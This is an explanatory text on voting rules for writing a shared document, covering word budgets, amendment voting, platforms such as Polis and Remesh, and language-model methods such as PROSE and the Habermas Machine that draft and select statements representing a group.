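A text can also be too long even if each paragraph deserves a place. Participatory budgeting has a similar problem because each project has a cost and the total must stay within a budget. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, describe the usual notion of a fair claim. A group whose members all approve certain projects can claim them if its share of the budget, proportional to its size, covers their cost.

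For a text, the size of a paragraph can be its number of words. Suppose the limit in the running example is 300 words, so each of the ten voters has 30 words to allocate.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90 | 105 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Approvals | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Words per supporter | 10 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

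Taking the most popular paragraphs first gives P1, P2 and P3, which total 285 words and include nothing that voter 10 approves. Voters 8, 9 and 10 make up 30 per cent of the group, so their share is 90 words, enough for either P5 or P6 but not both. If voters care about how many of the paragraphs they approve are in the text, the Method of Equal Shares proceeds as follows.

- It buys P4 first, at 8 words for each of voters 1 to 5, who have 22 left.
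- It buys P1 at 10 words for each of voters 1 to 9. Voters 1 to 5 now have 12 left, voters 6 to 9 have 20, and voter 10 still has 30.
- The seven supporters of P2 have only 100 words between them, five too few. The supporters of P3 have 80, ten too few.
- It buys P6 at 15 words for each of voters 8, 9 and 10. Nobody can afford anything else.

The text contains P1, P4 and P6 and has only 175 words. A paragraph with five approvals has kept out one with seven because the first is shorter. If voters instead value an approved paragraph by its length, the method looks for the lowest price per word and buys P1, P2 and P6, which total 240 words.

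Both versions leave part of the budget unspent, which Thach and colleagues describe as typical of the method. If the group then adds the most popular paragraph that still fits, both versions select P1, P2, P4 and P6, which total 280 words. To reduce the loss of total satisfaction, Thach and colleagues had a language model write and revise budgeting rules. On more than 600 real budget votes, these rules generally gave voters more total satisfaction than existing proportional rules, with similar fairness.

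Counting paragraphs also rewards writers who split them. If P2's writer cut it into three parts of 35 words, each supporter would have to cover 5 words per part, and the method would select all three parts before anything else. Counting words removes this incentive, because each supporter covers the same fraction of every word whether or not the paragraph is split. But it gives writers no reason to be brief.

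*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the organizers of a public vote on principles for an AI system decided how many to include. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution for its model and selected the same number from the public's statements, starting with those that had the most agreement across groups of voters. They chose this number partly because they expected their training method to work better on a text of familiar length, and they acknowledged that no "true" reference point existed.

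### Voting on amendments

Groups that write rules together often start from an existing text and vote on changes to it. Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregation over Metric Spaces*, model such decisions using a distance between possible outcomes. Each voter names an ideal outcome and prefers outcomes closer to it. The ideal also counts as a proposal, so every voter has an equal right to propose. When the outcomes are sets of paragraphs, the distance can be the Hamming distance, and an approval ballot is then a complete proposal for the text.

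Suppose the group starts with a blank page and needs a two-thirds majority for any change. Voter 7 proposes the items on their own ballot, P1, P2 and P5. Everyone except voter 10 is closer to this text than to the blank page, so it passes by nine votes to one. Someone then proposes replacing P5 with P3. Voters 1 to 6 prefer the change and the other four oppose it, so it fails. But if someone had proposed P1, P2 and P3 first, that text would have passed by seven votes to three, and the four supporters of P5 could not have changed it afterwards. The two-thirds rule makes the text stable, but it gives an advantage to whoever makes the first successful proposal. With a simple majority, the text with P3 would replace the one with P5.

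In *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces*, Shapiro and Talmon (2026) let each part of a constitution have its own distance measure, voting rule and required majority. Members first vote by naming their ideal versions, then submit public proposals, which pass only with the required supermajority. The constitution also sets the conditions for amending itself. Otherwise, a simple majority might be able to abolish a two-thirds requirement and then change anything else.

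In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents draft a constitution in stages. Each debater writes three or four articles, and an agent called the Secretary removes the duplicates and the names. The debaters comment on the pool and argue their cases. The Secretary then writes two to four articles with three to five points each, and the debaters vote for or against every point. This procedure prevents flooding and limits the length, but the final vote covers only the points the Secretary chose to write.

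The process in *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) has no such editor. Members can propose paragraphs and change their votes at any time, and the text updates continuously. A member's satisfaction is the share of their votes that match the outcome. Finanser and Talmon prove that total satisfaction is highest if each vote is weighted by one divided by the number of paragraphs that member has voted on, and if the text includes a paragraph when the weighted votes for it exceed those against.

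This weighting has a weakness in an open pool, because voters who reject bad paragraphs lose influence over the other paragraphs. Suppose every blank in the running example is a vote against, and someone adds five worthless paragraphs. Voters 1 to 6 vote against all five, while voters 7 to 10 ignore them. The first six have now voted on 13 paragraphs and the other four on eight. P3 has 6/13 = 0.46 in favour and 4/8 = 0.5 against, so it drops out although nobody has changed their vote on it.

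Finanser and Talmon also want the text to settle eventually, so that no further votes can change it. They prove that no rule that scores each paragraph from the current votes alone can guarantee this, unless it prevents some texts from ever winning, because members could always withdraw all their votes and start again as if they were a new group. They therefore propose rules that make the text harder to change as the process goes on. In simulations with language models as members, some of these rules quickly produced stable texts that satisfied the members well. However, people who join late or change their minds may find that the text can no longer change.

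## When voters read only part of the pool

Once a pool holds hundreds of items, nobody reads them all. Residents of Madrid made 27,309 proposals on the city's participation platform between 2015 and 2019 (Janssens and Van De Putte 2026, *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*). Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 76 hours. In a pool of that size, nearly every blank means that the voter never saw the item, yet majority rule, the mean rule and most other rules count it as a rejection.

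### Approvals per reader

Suppose the paragraphs in the running example appear on a web page with the newest at the top, so P8 comes first and P1 last. All ten voters read the first five paragraphs, but only voters 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 read to the end.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals if everyone reads everything | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
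| Readers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Approvals received | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Approvals per reader | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

P1 now ties with P4. No paragraph has more than five approvals from ten voters, so a strict majority rule selects no paragraphs. The mean rule chooses P1, P2, P4 and P5, so it includes P5 but leaves out the more popular P3.

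Dividing each paragraph's approvals by its number of readers restores the original order, and selecting the paragraphs approved by more than half of their readers again gives P1 to P3. A platform can do this only if it records what each voter saw and marked. Net approval (approvals minus disapprovals), which many platforms use, has the same problem if people vote only on what they see. An item that 55 per cent of 300 readers like scores 165 − 135 = 30, the same as an item that 80 per cent of 50 readers like (40 − 10).

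The correction works here because the five persistent readers happen to resemble the whole group. If voters 6 to 10 had read on instead, P2 would have had two approvals from five readers and P3 one from five, so only P1 would have passed. Dividing by the number of readers corrects for how many people saw an item, but it doesn't correct for readers whose views differ from the whole group's.

If the platform decides who sees what, it can correct for that too, by counting each approval as one divided by the probability that this voter would see the item. Suppose it shows P3 to each of voters 1 to 5 with probability 1/5 and to all the others. On average, one of the first five sees P3, and that approval counts as five. Voter 6's approval counts as one, so the estimate averages six approvals, the true number. But the estimate is less stable. About one time in three, none of the first five sees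 P3, and the estimate is only one approval.

Rates based on few votes can also mislead. Suppose 200 paragraphs each appeal to exactly half of the voters, and five people read each one. Each paragraph has a 1 in 32 chance of unanimous approval, so about six of the 200 will have a perfect score and rank above a paragraph that 80 of 100 readers approved. One remedy is to add two votes to every count, one of them an approval. Two approvals from two readers then give 75 per cent, and 80 from 100 give 79 per cent, but five from five still give 86 per cent. Ranking by the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is stricter. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a lower end of 57 per cent for five out of five and 71 per cent for 80 out of 100.

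A group can work out beforehand how many votes it needs. About 100 votes are enough to estimate an item's approval rate to within ten percentage points, so a pool of 200 items needs about 20,000 votes, or 1,000 people who read 20 items each.

### The order of the list

Most platforms let people scroll through a list, so its order largely determines which items they see. Janssens and Van De Putte cite studies of search engines in which the top results get most of the attention and most people never look past the first page. They find that platforms sort proposals in very different ways and rarely explain why.

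Listing proposals by date makes a proposal's success depend on when it was posted. People then have a reason to post just after the call opens or just before it closes, or to post the same proposal again every other day. In an approval vote, reposting also fills the pool with copies.

Listing proposals by number of approvals favours those already ahead. If two proposed paragraphs are equally good, the first to get an approval moves to the top, and if newcomers read only the top one, the other never gets one. A large group of like-minded users can also approve many proposals and push everyone else's down the list.

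A separate random order for each user avoids both problems, and Janssens and Van De Putte concede that it may do better than either. They object that users may see mostly proposals that hardly anyone supports, and that users lose the chance to draw attention to a good one. Random order also needs enough readers. If 1,000 people each read 20 random proposals from the 868 on a site they use as an example, each proposal gets about 23 readers. With Madrid's 27,309 proposals, nearly half would get none.

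The best order also depends on what the list is for. Janssens and Van De Putte think a list that sets the agenda of a committee meeting should reflect the size of the groups behind the proposals. In their view, giving everyone some hearing matters more than proportionality while people are still writing and discussing proposals.

### How Polis decides what to show

Polis, the discussion platform mentioned earlier, shows participants one statement at a time instead of a list, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*. The organizers post a question and usually a few opening statements. Participants can vote agree, disagree or pass on each statement they see, and they can add their own, which moderators may screen. Unlike not seeing a statement, passing counts as a vote, so it lowers the statement's agreement rate just as a disagreement does.

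The software picks the next statement at random, with unequal chances. A statement's chance is proportional to its priority:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the share of voters who agreed and P is the share who passed, each with the one-and-two correction above. E is high for statements that help place people on a map of opinion, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a new statement, 2 after 15 votes and almost 1 after 50.

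If E is zero for every statement, a new statement has a priority of (1/2 × 1/2 × 9)² = 5.1. A statement with 100 votes, including 80 agrees and 5 passes, has a priority of 0.56. With only 20 agrees, its priority would be 0.04. The new statement is therefore nine times as likely to come up as the popular one, which is 15 times as likely to come up as the unpopular one. *Comment Routing*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but that people may also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language.

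Popular statements therefore collect extra votes, so counting raw agreements would reward their popularity twice. Using agreement rates avoids most of this problem. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says that any accepted statement might come up for any participant at any time, so no statement is shut out. But people who come early never see later statements unless they return. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements get more votes. If activists arrive first, their views will also affect the rates of early statements more than those of later ones.

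### Groups and statements that bridge them

Polis reports which statements have support across groups with different opinions, and it identifies those groups from the votes. Its software codes agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It replaces each missing vote with that statement's average vote and drops people who voted fewer than seven times. It then places the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation in their votes as possible, and groups them into two to five clusters.

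Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre. Polis therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number that person voted on. The distance doubles for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc", and the way Polis selects statements violates that treatment's assumptions.

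To rank statements, Polis multiplies the corrected agreement rates of all the groups. With groups of 900 and 100 people, a statement accepted by 890 people in the first group and 5 in the second scores 891/902 × 6/102 = 0.06. A statement accepted by 70 per cent of each group scores 0.49, although it has 195 fewer supporters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority, since even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

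The score depends on the number of groups. Approval by 70 per cent of every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so no fixed score can serve as a quota. The correction for few votes also counts a group in which nobody has seen a statement as half in favour, so a statement that one group would reject can do well as long as that group has not seen it.

Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group instead of by the product of the rates. The organizers usually define the groups beforehand. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that the two measures can disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60 per cent of each group approve, the product is 0.36 and the minimum is 0.6. If all 30 members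 of the small group and 30 of the other 70 people approve, the product rises and the minimum falls, both to 0.43. For given group sizes, the product is proportional to the number of pairs of supporters from different groups, which is 42 × 18 = 756 in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second.

Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms rely on a single division of the participants. They propose averaging over many divisions, one for each statement, between those who approve it and those who don't. In one such measure, *pairwise disagreement*, a statement's score is the number of statements on which two of its supporters' ballots differ, summed over all pairs of its supporters.

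The running example is too small for Polis, which needs dozens of people, but it shows how the measures differ. Suppose that the groups are voters 1 to 6 and voters 7 to 10, and that a blank means disagreement.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Product of group rates (Polis) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
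| Lowest group rate (Remesh) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 98 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

P7 comes third under the minimum because it has one supporter in each group. If voter 6 were in the second group, P7 would fall to zero and P3 would rise to 0.2. Pairwise disagreement does not depend on how voters are grouped. Under it, P4 scores zero because the five people who approve P4 agree on everything else, and P5 ranks above P3. The top three paragraphs are P1, P2 and P5, which proportional approval voting also selects.

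In tests on French presidential elections and on Polis data, the measures that Blair and colleagues propose were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own. None of these measures determines how many statements to choose. They also reward agreement between people who otherwise disagree, which differs from giving each group a share. For the second aim, Polis separately lists statements typical of each group, using the ratio of the agreement rate inside the group to the rate outside it. In the running example, P5 has the highest ratio in the second group, at 6.7, and P3 has the highest in the first, at 5.3, compared with only 1.3 for P1.

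### Two public consultations

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether and how to regulate Uber. Facilitators invited Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and the general public, partly through Facebook advertisements. According to Small and colleagues, nearly 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered by another, and the software dropped people with fewer than seven votes. The result is based on the remaining 98 statements, about half of the total, and 1,238 participants, less than two-thirds.

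The votes split the participants into a group for Uber and a group against it. Both groups supported liability insurance, fair regulation and better taxi services. Agreement depended a good deal on wording, as the group against Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. A moderator who had merged two such statements as duplicates would have lost this point of agreement. The two dimensions of the map captured only 28 per cent of the variation in the votes, which lends some support to the objection that one division into groups misses a lot.

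Small and colleagues present the statements as material for later talks and legislation. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further and used the votes of about 1,000 Americans to determine the text of a public constitution, which consists of the 95 statements with the most agreement across groups.

This selection rule tends to leave out both sides of a contested question. If 95 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of an equally large group accept a principle, and the figures are reversed for the opposite principle, both score about 0.1. A vaguer principle that three-quarters of each group accept scores 0.56. The resulting text is likely to be consistent and widely acceptable, but it contains few of the principles that one group cares about most and the other rejects.

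Partial voting also makes selection near the cut-off uncertain. If 1,000 people each voted on 30 of 600 statements, every statement would have about 50 votes, or 25 from each of two equal groups. The standard error of a group's agreement rate would then be up to ten percentage points, so many of the places near the cut-off would depend on chance.

### What partial ballots can prove

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) note in *Generative Social Choice* that choosing statements on such a platform amounts to electing a committee, so one can ask whether the chosen statements meet the proportionality conditions described earlier. When ballots have gaps, the answer may be unknown. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* therefore considers separately whether the committee would satisfy justified representation under at least one way of filling the gaps and whether it would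 under every way.

In this example, the text consists of P1, P2 and P3, with k = 3, and voters 7, 8 and 9 never saw these paragraphs. They and voter 10 approve P5, and four voters are enough for a claim. The text satisfies the condition if at least one of voters 7, 8 and 9 would have approved one of its paragraphs, and violates it otherwise. The text therefore possibly, but not necessarily, satisfies the condition.

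A group could instead ask a random sample of people to read everything. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* studies how many complete ballots are enough to find a set of k items that is very likely to be proportional for the whole population. In the worst case, the number grows at least as fast as k³. The paper introduces a rule that satisfies the strict condition EJR+ with roughly k⁴ ballots, while direct adaptations of existing rules need about k⁵. The new rule finds a set with a nearly maximal PAV score, then improves it by swapping large blocks of items and then smaller ones.

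The hard case behind the lower bound has k + 1 groups that each approve a different item. One group is just large enough to claim a place, and the others are slightly too small. One item must be left out, and it can be any except the largest group's. With t sampled ballots, each group has about t/k of them, give or take √(t/k), and the largest group leads by only about t/k². The lead exceeds the sampling error once t/k² is greater than √(t/k), or equivalently, once t exceeds k³.

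The size of the pool matters much less. The number of ballots required for the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so a pool of 10,000 needs about twice as many as a pool of 100. But each sampled person has to judge the entire pool, which is feasible for a paid citizens' panel if the pool has 100 paragraphs and hardly feasible if it has 10,000.

A slightly stricter condition can be impossible to guarantee from a sample, even one that leaves out a single ballot. Suppose ten voters choose two items, and any group of more than n/(k + 1) voters, here more than 3⅓, can claim a place. Three groups of three, three and four voters each approve their own item, so only the group of four has a claim. If one of its ballots is missing, the other nine form three groups of three, and nobody can tell which item has to be in. Similarly, no fixed number of ballots is enough to check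 whether a given set satisfies even the ordinary condition, because a group may be just above or just below the required size.

Such close calls may be rare. If some item has the approval of a constant share of the population, as P1 does in the running example, about k² ballots are enough for justified representation. The paper also drew samples of 10 to 250 ballots from five city budget votes in Warsaw and Amsterdam, mostly chosen because proportional sets are hard to find there. It repeated each test 500 times and ignored project costs. The proportional rules needed far fewer ballots than the theory allows for, though the Method of Equal Shares often needed more than PAV. The experiment measures how well a sample reproduces the full vote, so it can't show what the voters would have marked if they had read every project.

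### Asking the next voter the right question

When nobody reads the whole pool, what a platform can learn depends on which statements each person sees together. Suppose 100 statements are open, each person votes on ten, and the platform must check whether a set of five represents people well. To confirm that someone approves a sixth statement but none of the five, it needs that person's votes on all six. If it picks ten statements at random for each person, only about one person in 5.7 million sees all six.

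An adaptive method solves this by choosing questions based on earlier answers. It first finds a popular statement and shows it to everyone who comes later, then looks for the statement most popular among those who reject the first, and so on. Once it has chosen five, each new participant votes on those and on five of the other 95, so one in 19 votes on any given one of the 95 as well as all five chosen statements. With 10,000 participants, that is more than 500 people per statement. Researchers have proved that an adaptive method can satisfy common notions of fair representation even if each participant votes on a small fraction of the statements, and the method also gave representative results on real data.

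*Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* points out that when each person answers only a few questions, the number of people must grow in proportion to the pool, because every statement needs readers. Sampling complete ballots avoids this problem. If each person votes on 20 statements and each statement needs 50 votes, a pool of 1,000 takes 2,500 people, and doubling the pool doubles that number. Anyone who adds a statement therefore uses up some of the other participants' time, even if the statement never gets into the text.

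## When any text can be a candidate

Every rule so far chooses from existing texts. A group can also treat every text that anyone could write as a candidate. Nobody can list all of these texts, so the group can explore them only by asking for new ones and finding out who would approve them.

Suppose the text in the running example has room for two paragraphs, each of which should speak for half of the voters. Voters 1 to 5 all approve P4. Voters 6 to 10 have no existing paragraph that they all approve, because voter 10 doesn't approve P1 and voter 6 doesn't approve P5. A writer who knew their opinions might find wording that all five would accept.

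### Two kinds of query

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose using a language model as that writer. People explain their opinions in their own words, and an algorithm uses two kinds of query to turn the opinions into a *slate*, a set of k statements.

- A *discriminative query* takes one person and one statement and returns the rating that the person would give the statement. With approval ballots, it answers whether this person would approve the text.
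- A *generative query* takes a group of people and a number r. It returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. With approval ballots, this is a statement that at least r members approve, if there is one.

The number r sets how many members the statement should appeal to. If r is 1, the statement only has to appeal strongly to one member. If r is the size of the group, the goal is to find the statement that makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.

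Fish and colleagues first prove what their algorithm guarantees if every answer is correct. They then test how close a language model comes to answering correctly. The proofs don't depend on any particular model, so they will still hold for better ones.

### Balanced justified representation

Justified representation lets a slate neglect large groups. In the earlier example, the slate of a, c and d satisfies it, although 98 of the 100 voters approve a and b, and only one voter each approves c and d. *Balanced justified representation* (BJR) prevents this by assigning each person one statement from the slate, so that each statement represents n/k people, rounded up or down. A group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint if there is some text, written or unwritten, that all of them would rate at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.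 The slate satisfies BJR if some assignment leaves no group with a valid complaint.

In the example, a can represent at most 34 people, so at least 64 of the 98 are assigned c or d, which they don't approve, even though they all approve a and b. Since 34 people are enough for a complaint, the slate fails. With a, b and c, only 31 of the 98 need to be assigned c. That is too few for a complaint, so the slate passes.

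Extended justified representation would also rule out a, c and d, but it adds up the benefit a person gets from all the chosen statements, which Fish and colleagues think is wrong for summaries of opinion. Suppose two statements must represent two people. Each person could get a statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, or there could be two compromises that both people rate 2. Adding up favours the compromises, because each person's total is 4 instead of 3. BJR requires the two personal statements, because each person has only one representative and prefers a 3 to a 2.

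### The algorithm and why it works

With 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It runs a generative query on all 100 people with r = 20, which returns the statement with the best 20th-highest rating.
2. It uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who rate this statement highest. The statement represents them, and they leave.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

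The slate satisfies BJR. If 20 people would all rate some text at least 4, then all 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which any of them leaves. The generative query in that round therefore returns a statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is at least 4. The 20 people who leave all rate this statement at least 4, so at least one member of the group has a representative that they rate at least 4, as BJR requires.

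This proof needs generative queries that cover everyone still present, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If each query may cover at most 16 of the 100 people, no algorithm can guarantee even justified representation. Suppose everyone likes one popular statement, and for every set of 16 people there is also a statement that only they like. Each query can then return one of these 16-person statements. Five of them represent at most 80 people, so at least 20 people get no statement they like, although they all like the popular one.

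Fish and colleagues consider such cases contrived, since they require a separate statement for every possible group. If opinions have more structure, querying a random sample is enough. The sample size depends on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest group in which every subset has a statement that would appeal to its members and no one else in the group. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 4. The sample then has to grow roughly with k⁴, but not with the number of people, so in principle a whole country could take part.

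### A pilot on chatbot personalization

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The participants answered four questions in their own words and rated how well each of six example statements captured their opinion, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "perfectly".

In the discriminative query, the model GPT-4 used a participant's answers and ratings to predict their next rating. When the researchers withheld one of the six known ratings, the prediction was typically within one step of it, with a bias towards the middle of the scale.

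Writing statements was harder. The output of a single prompt depended on its wording and on the order of the participants, and with many participants the statements tended to be "milquetoast". The researchers therefore generated several candidates from different subsets of participants and used the discriminative queries to pick the best. Subsets with similar opinions worked best overall, but the best candidate came from another source in about two-thirds of the trials.

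Four of the five statements in the final slate were mainly about privacy or control over one's data, and the fifth was about avoiding false information. This is lopsided but plausible, since 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy or user control themselves.

A second sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers matched each statement with 20 people so that the total rating was as high as possible. Seventy-five people said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated any of the other four statements higher than their assigned one, so these were also the highest ratings each person gave.

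The result is encouraging, but there was no rival slate for comparison. GPT-4 wrote one of the six example statements, that chatbots should always offer an opt-out, before it was given any participant's answers. In the first sample, 49 people said that the statement captured their opinion perfectly. Participants in the two samples had read different material beforehand, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a good part of the 75 per cent may be due to statements about privacy and control being easy to agree with.

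### A limit on words instead of a number

The pilot needed k in advance and set no limit on statement length. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia replace k with a budget of B words for the whole slate. A group among n people may claim a statement of c words if it has at least c × n/B members. With 100 people and 200 words, each person's share is two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 people and a ten-word statement needs five. The slate might contain five statements of 40 words or twenty of ten words, depending on how opinions are distributed.

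Their condition, *cost-BJR*, again gives each person one representative, but a longer statement has to represent more people. Suppose nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. Cost-BJR gives the common opinion nine-tenths of the words. Without the balance requirement, a slate could give both opinions the same space, which would mislead readers.

The algorithm starts with everyone present, the highest rating level and a very low word limit.

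1. A generative query returns the statement within the word limit that the most remaining people would rate at the current level or above.
2. Discriminative queries identify these supporters.
3. If there are enough supporters to pay for the statement's length, the statement joins the slate. As many supporters leave as the length requires, starting with those who rate it highest.
4. If there are too few, the algorithm raises the word limit and tries again.
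5. When the word limit reaches the end of its range or exceeds the remaining budget, the algorithm lowers the rating level by one and starts again with short statements.

At the lowest level everyone accepts any statement, so everyone ends up with a representative, though some may have a poor one. With exact answers the slate satisfies cost-BJR, for much the same reason as before. If a group's share of the length budget covered a text that all its members rate 5, the algorithm would have searched for a text of that length at level 5 before removing any of them, and would have found one with enough supporters.

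The votes now determine the number of statements, but someone still has to choose the total length, which also sets how large a group must be to claim a statement. If the budget in the example rises from 200 to 400 words, a group needs 10 people instead of 20 to claim a 40-word statement.

### What errors do to the guarantee

Language models make mistakes, so Boehmer and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee survives them. They allow four kinds of error:

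- A predicted rating may be off by up to β levels.
- A generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have.
- Those supporters may rate it up to δ levels lower than they should.
- The model may search only among texts up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. GPT-4o, the model they used, often wrote less than the limit allowed.

A group may then need to be 1/(γμ) times as large to have a guaranteed claim, and its members may end up 2β + δ levels worse off than they should be. The prediction error β counts twice because the algorithm may underrate the text the group would like and overrate the one it gets.

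Suppose predictions can be off by one level, generated statements reach 80 per cent of the possible supporters, and the model searches up to 90 per cent of the permitted length. The required group size then grows by a factor of 1/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.39, so a 40-word statement needs 28 people instead of 20. All 28 could rate the missing statement 5 and their own statement 3 without violating the guarantee, which makes it weak on a five-level scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on 2β + δ, and that the required group size can't be much smaller if the slate contains many statements.

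To get the guarantee, the algorithm has to try every possible word limit and repeat the search at several rating levels, which takes many more queries. In simulations with random errors, the version with fewer queries did almost as well, and both did much better than the worst case.

### Drug reviews and a Polis deliberation

Boehmer and colleagues tested a working version, called PROSE, on four sets of texts. Three came from an online collection of drug reviews, each with 80 reviewers and a budget of 160 words. The fourth came from a Polis deliberation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with 41 people and a budget of 164 words. The researchers chose the reviews to include both high and low ratings, because most obesity patients in the original data were very satisfied. For Bowling Green, they chose participants whose suggestions overlapped.

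They compared PROSE with four simpler methods. One is the same algorithm with five statements of any length. Another clusters the texts and writes one statement per cluster, with a length that matches the cluster's size. The other two ask GPT-4o, in a single prompt, for a proportional slate, given either people's texts or only the topic. In the table, the first figure is the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give their statement. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 test statements that would give some group a valid complaint.

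| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, selected ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt with people's texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
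| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE has the best figure in every column. The slates of five statements were two to three times as long as the budget and still did worse, apparently because five statements could not cover the whole range of opinion. But on the obesity reviews, PROSE's lead over the five-statement slates and the topic-only prompt could be due to chance (p = 0.22 and 0.05, respectively).

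The larger problem is that the ratings came from GPT-4o rather than from the reviewers or residents. The prompt differed from the one inside PROSE, and Boehmer and colleagues report that the two sets of predicted ratings correlate only weakly. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that the two sets can't both be accurate. The test statements also came from PROSE's own runs, so the test could not reveal a popular text that the model never generated.

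PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes and roughly 10 to 25 million input tokens (word fragments) per slate, which is acceptable for a public consultation. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), on making a chatbot's answers represent many perspectives, considers the approach representative but too demanding to run for every answer.

### One text for everyone: the Habermas Machine

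A group that needs a single common statement can't use different statements to represent different members. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for this task. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The members then rank a few such winners themselves, criticize the top-ranked statement, and vote again on revised versions.

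*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, in which people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided after the discussion than before. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election improved the statements more than any other component did. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share.

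The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every pair of texts by majority and always picks the text that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that such a rule can override a minority whenever a slight majority wants to. The machine's good record with minorities is an average over experiments and is not guaranteed in a particular group. In the earlier three-draft example, the Schulze method picks A, which four of the ten people like least, while Moulin's proportional veto leaves only B.

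### A veto over texts nobody has written

Moulin's principle gives each group a veto over a share of the options, but a share of all possible texts has no obvious meaning. Chooi and colleagues therefore start from a source that produces texts at random, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and measure a set of texts by the probability that the source produces one of them. A group with a share t of the voters can block a text if there is a set of texts with probability above 1 − t + ε that every member prefers to the blocked text, where ε is a small tolerance that slightly weakens every veto. With ε = 0.05, a group of 30 per cent can block a text if its members agree that more than 75 per cent of what the source produces is better.

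The tolerance ensures that some text always survives. If each of the n voters in turn strikes out their least favourite remaining texts, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n, then texts with a total probability of at least ε are left, and no group can block any of them. Without a tolerance there may be no such text, for example when there is an endless series of texts, each less probable than the last, and everyone prefers each text to all those before it.

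To find an unblocked text, Chooi and colleagues draw texts from the source, then repeatedly pick a voter at random and remove that voter's least favourite of the remaining texts until one is left. The number of texts and questions required grows roughly as 1/ε², regardless of the number of voters or the variety of texts.

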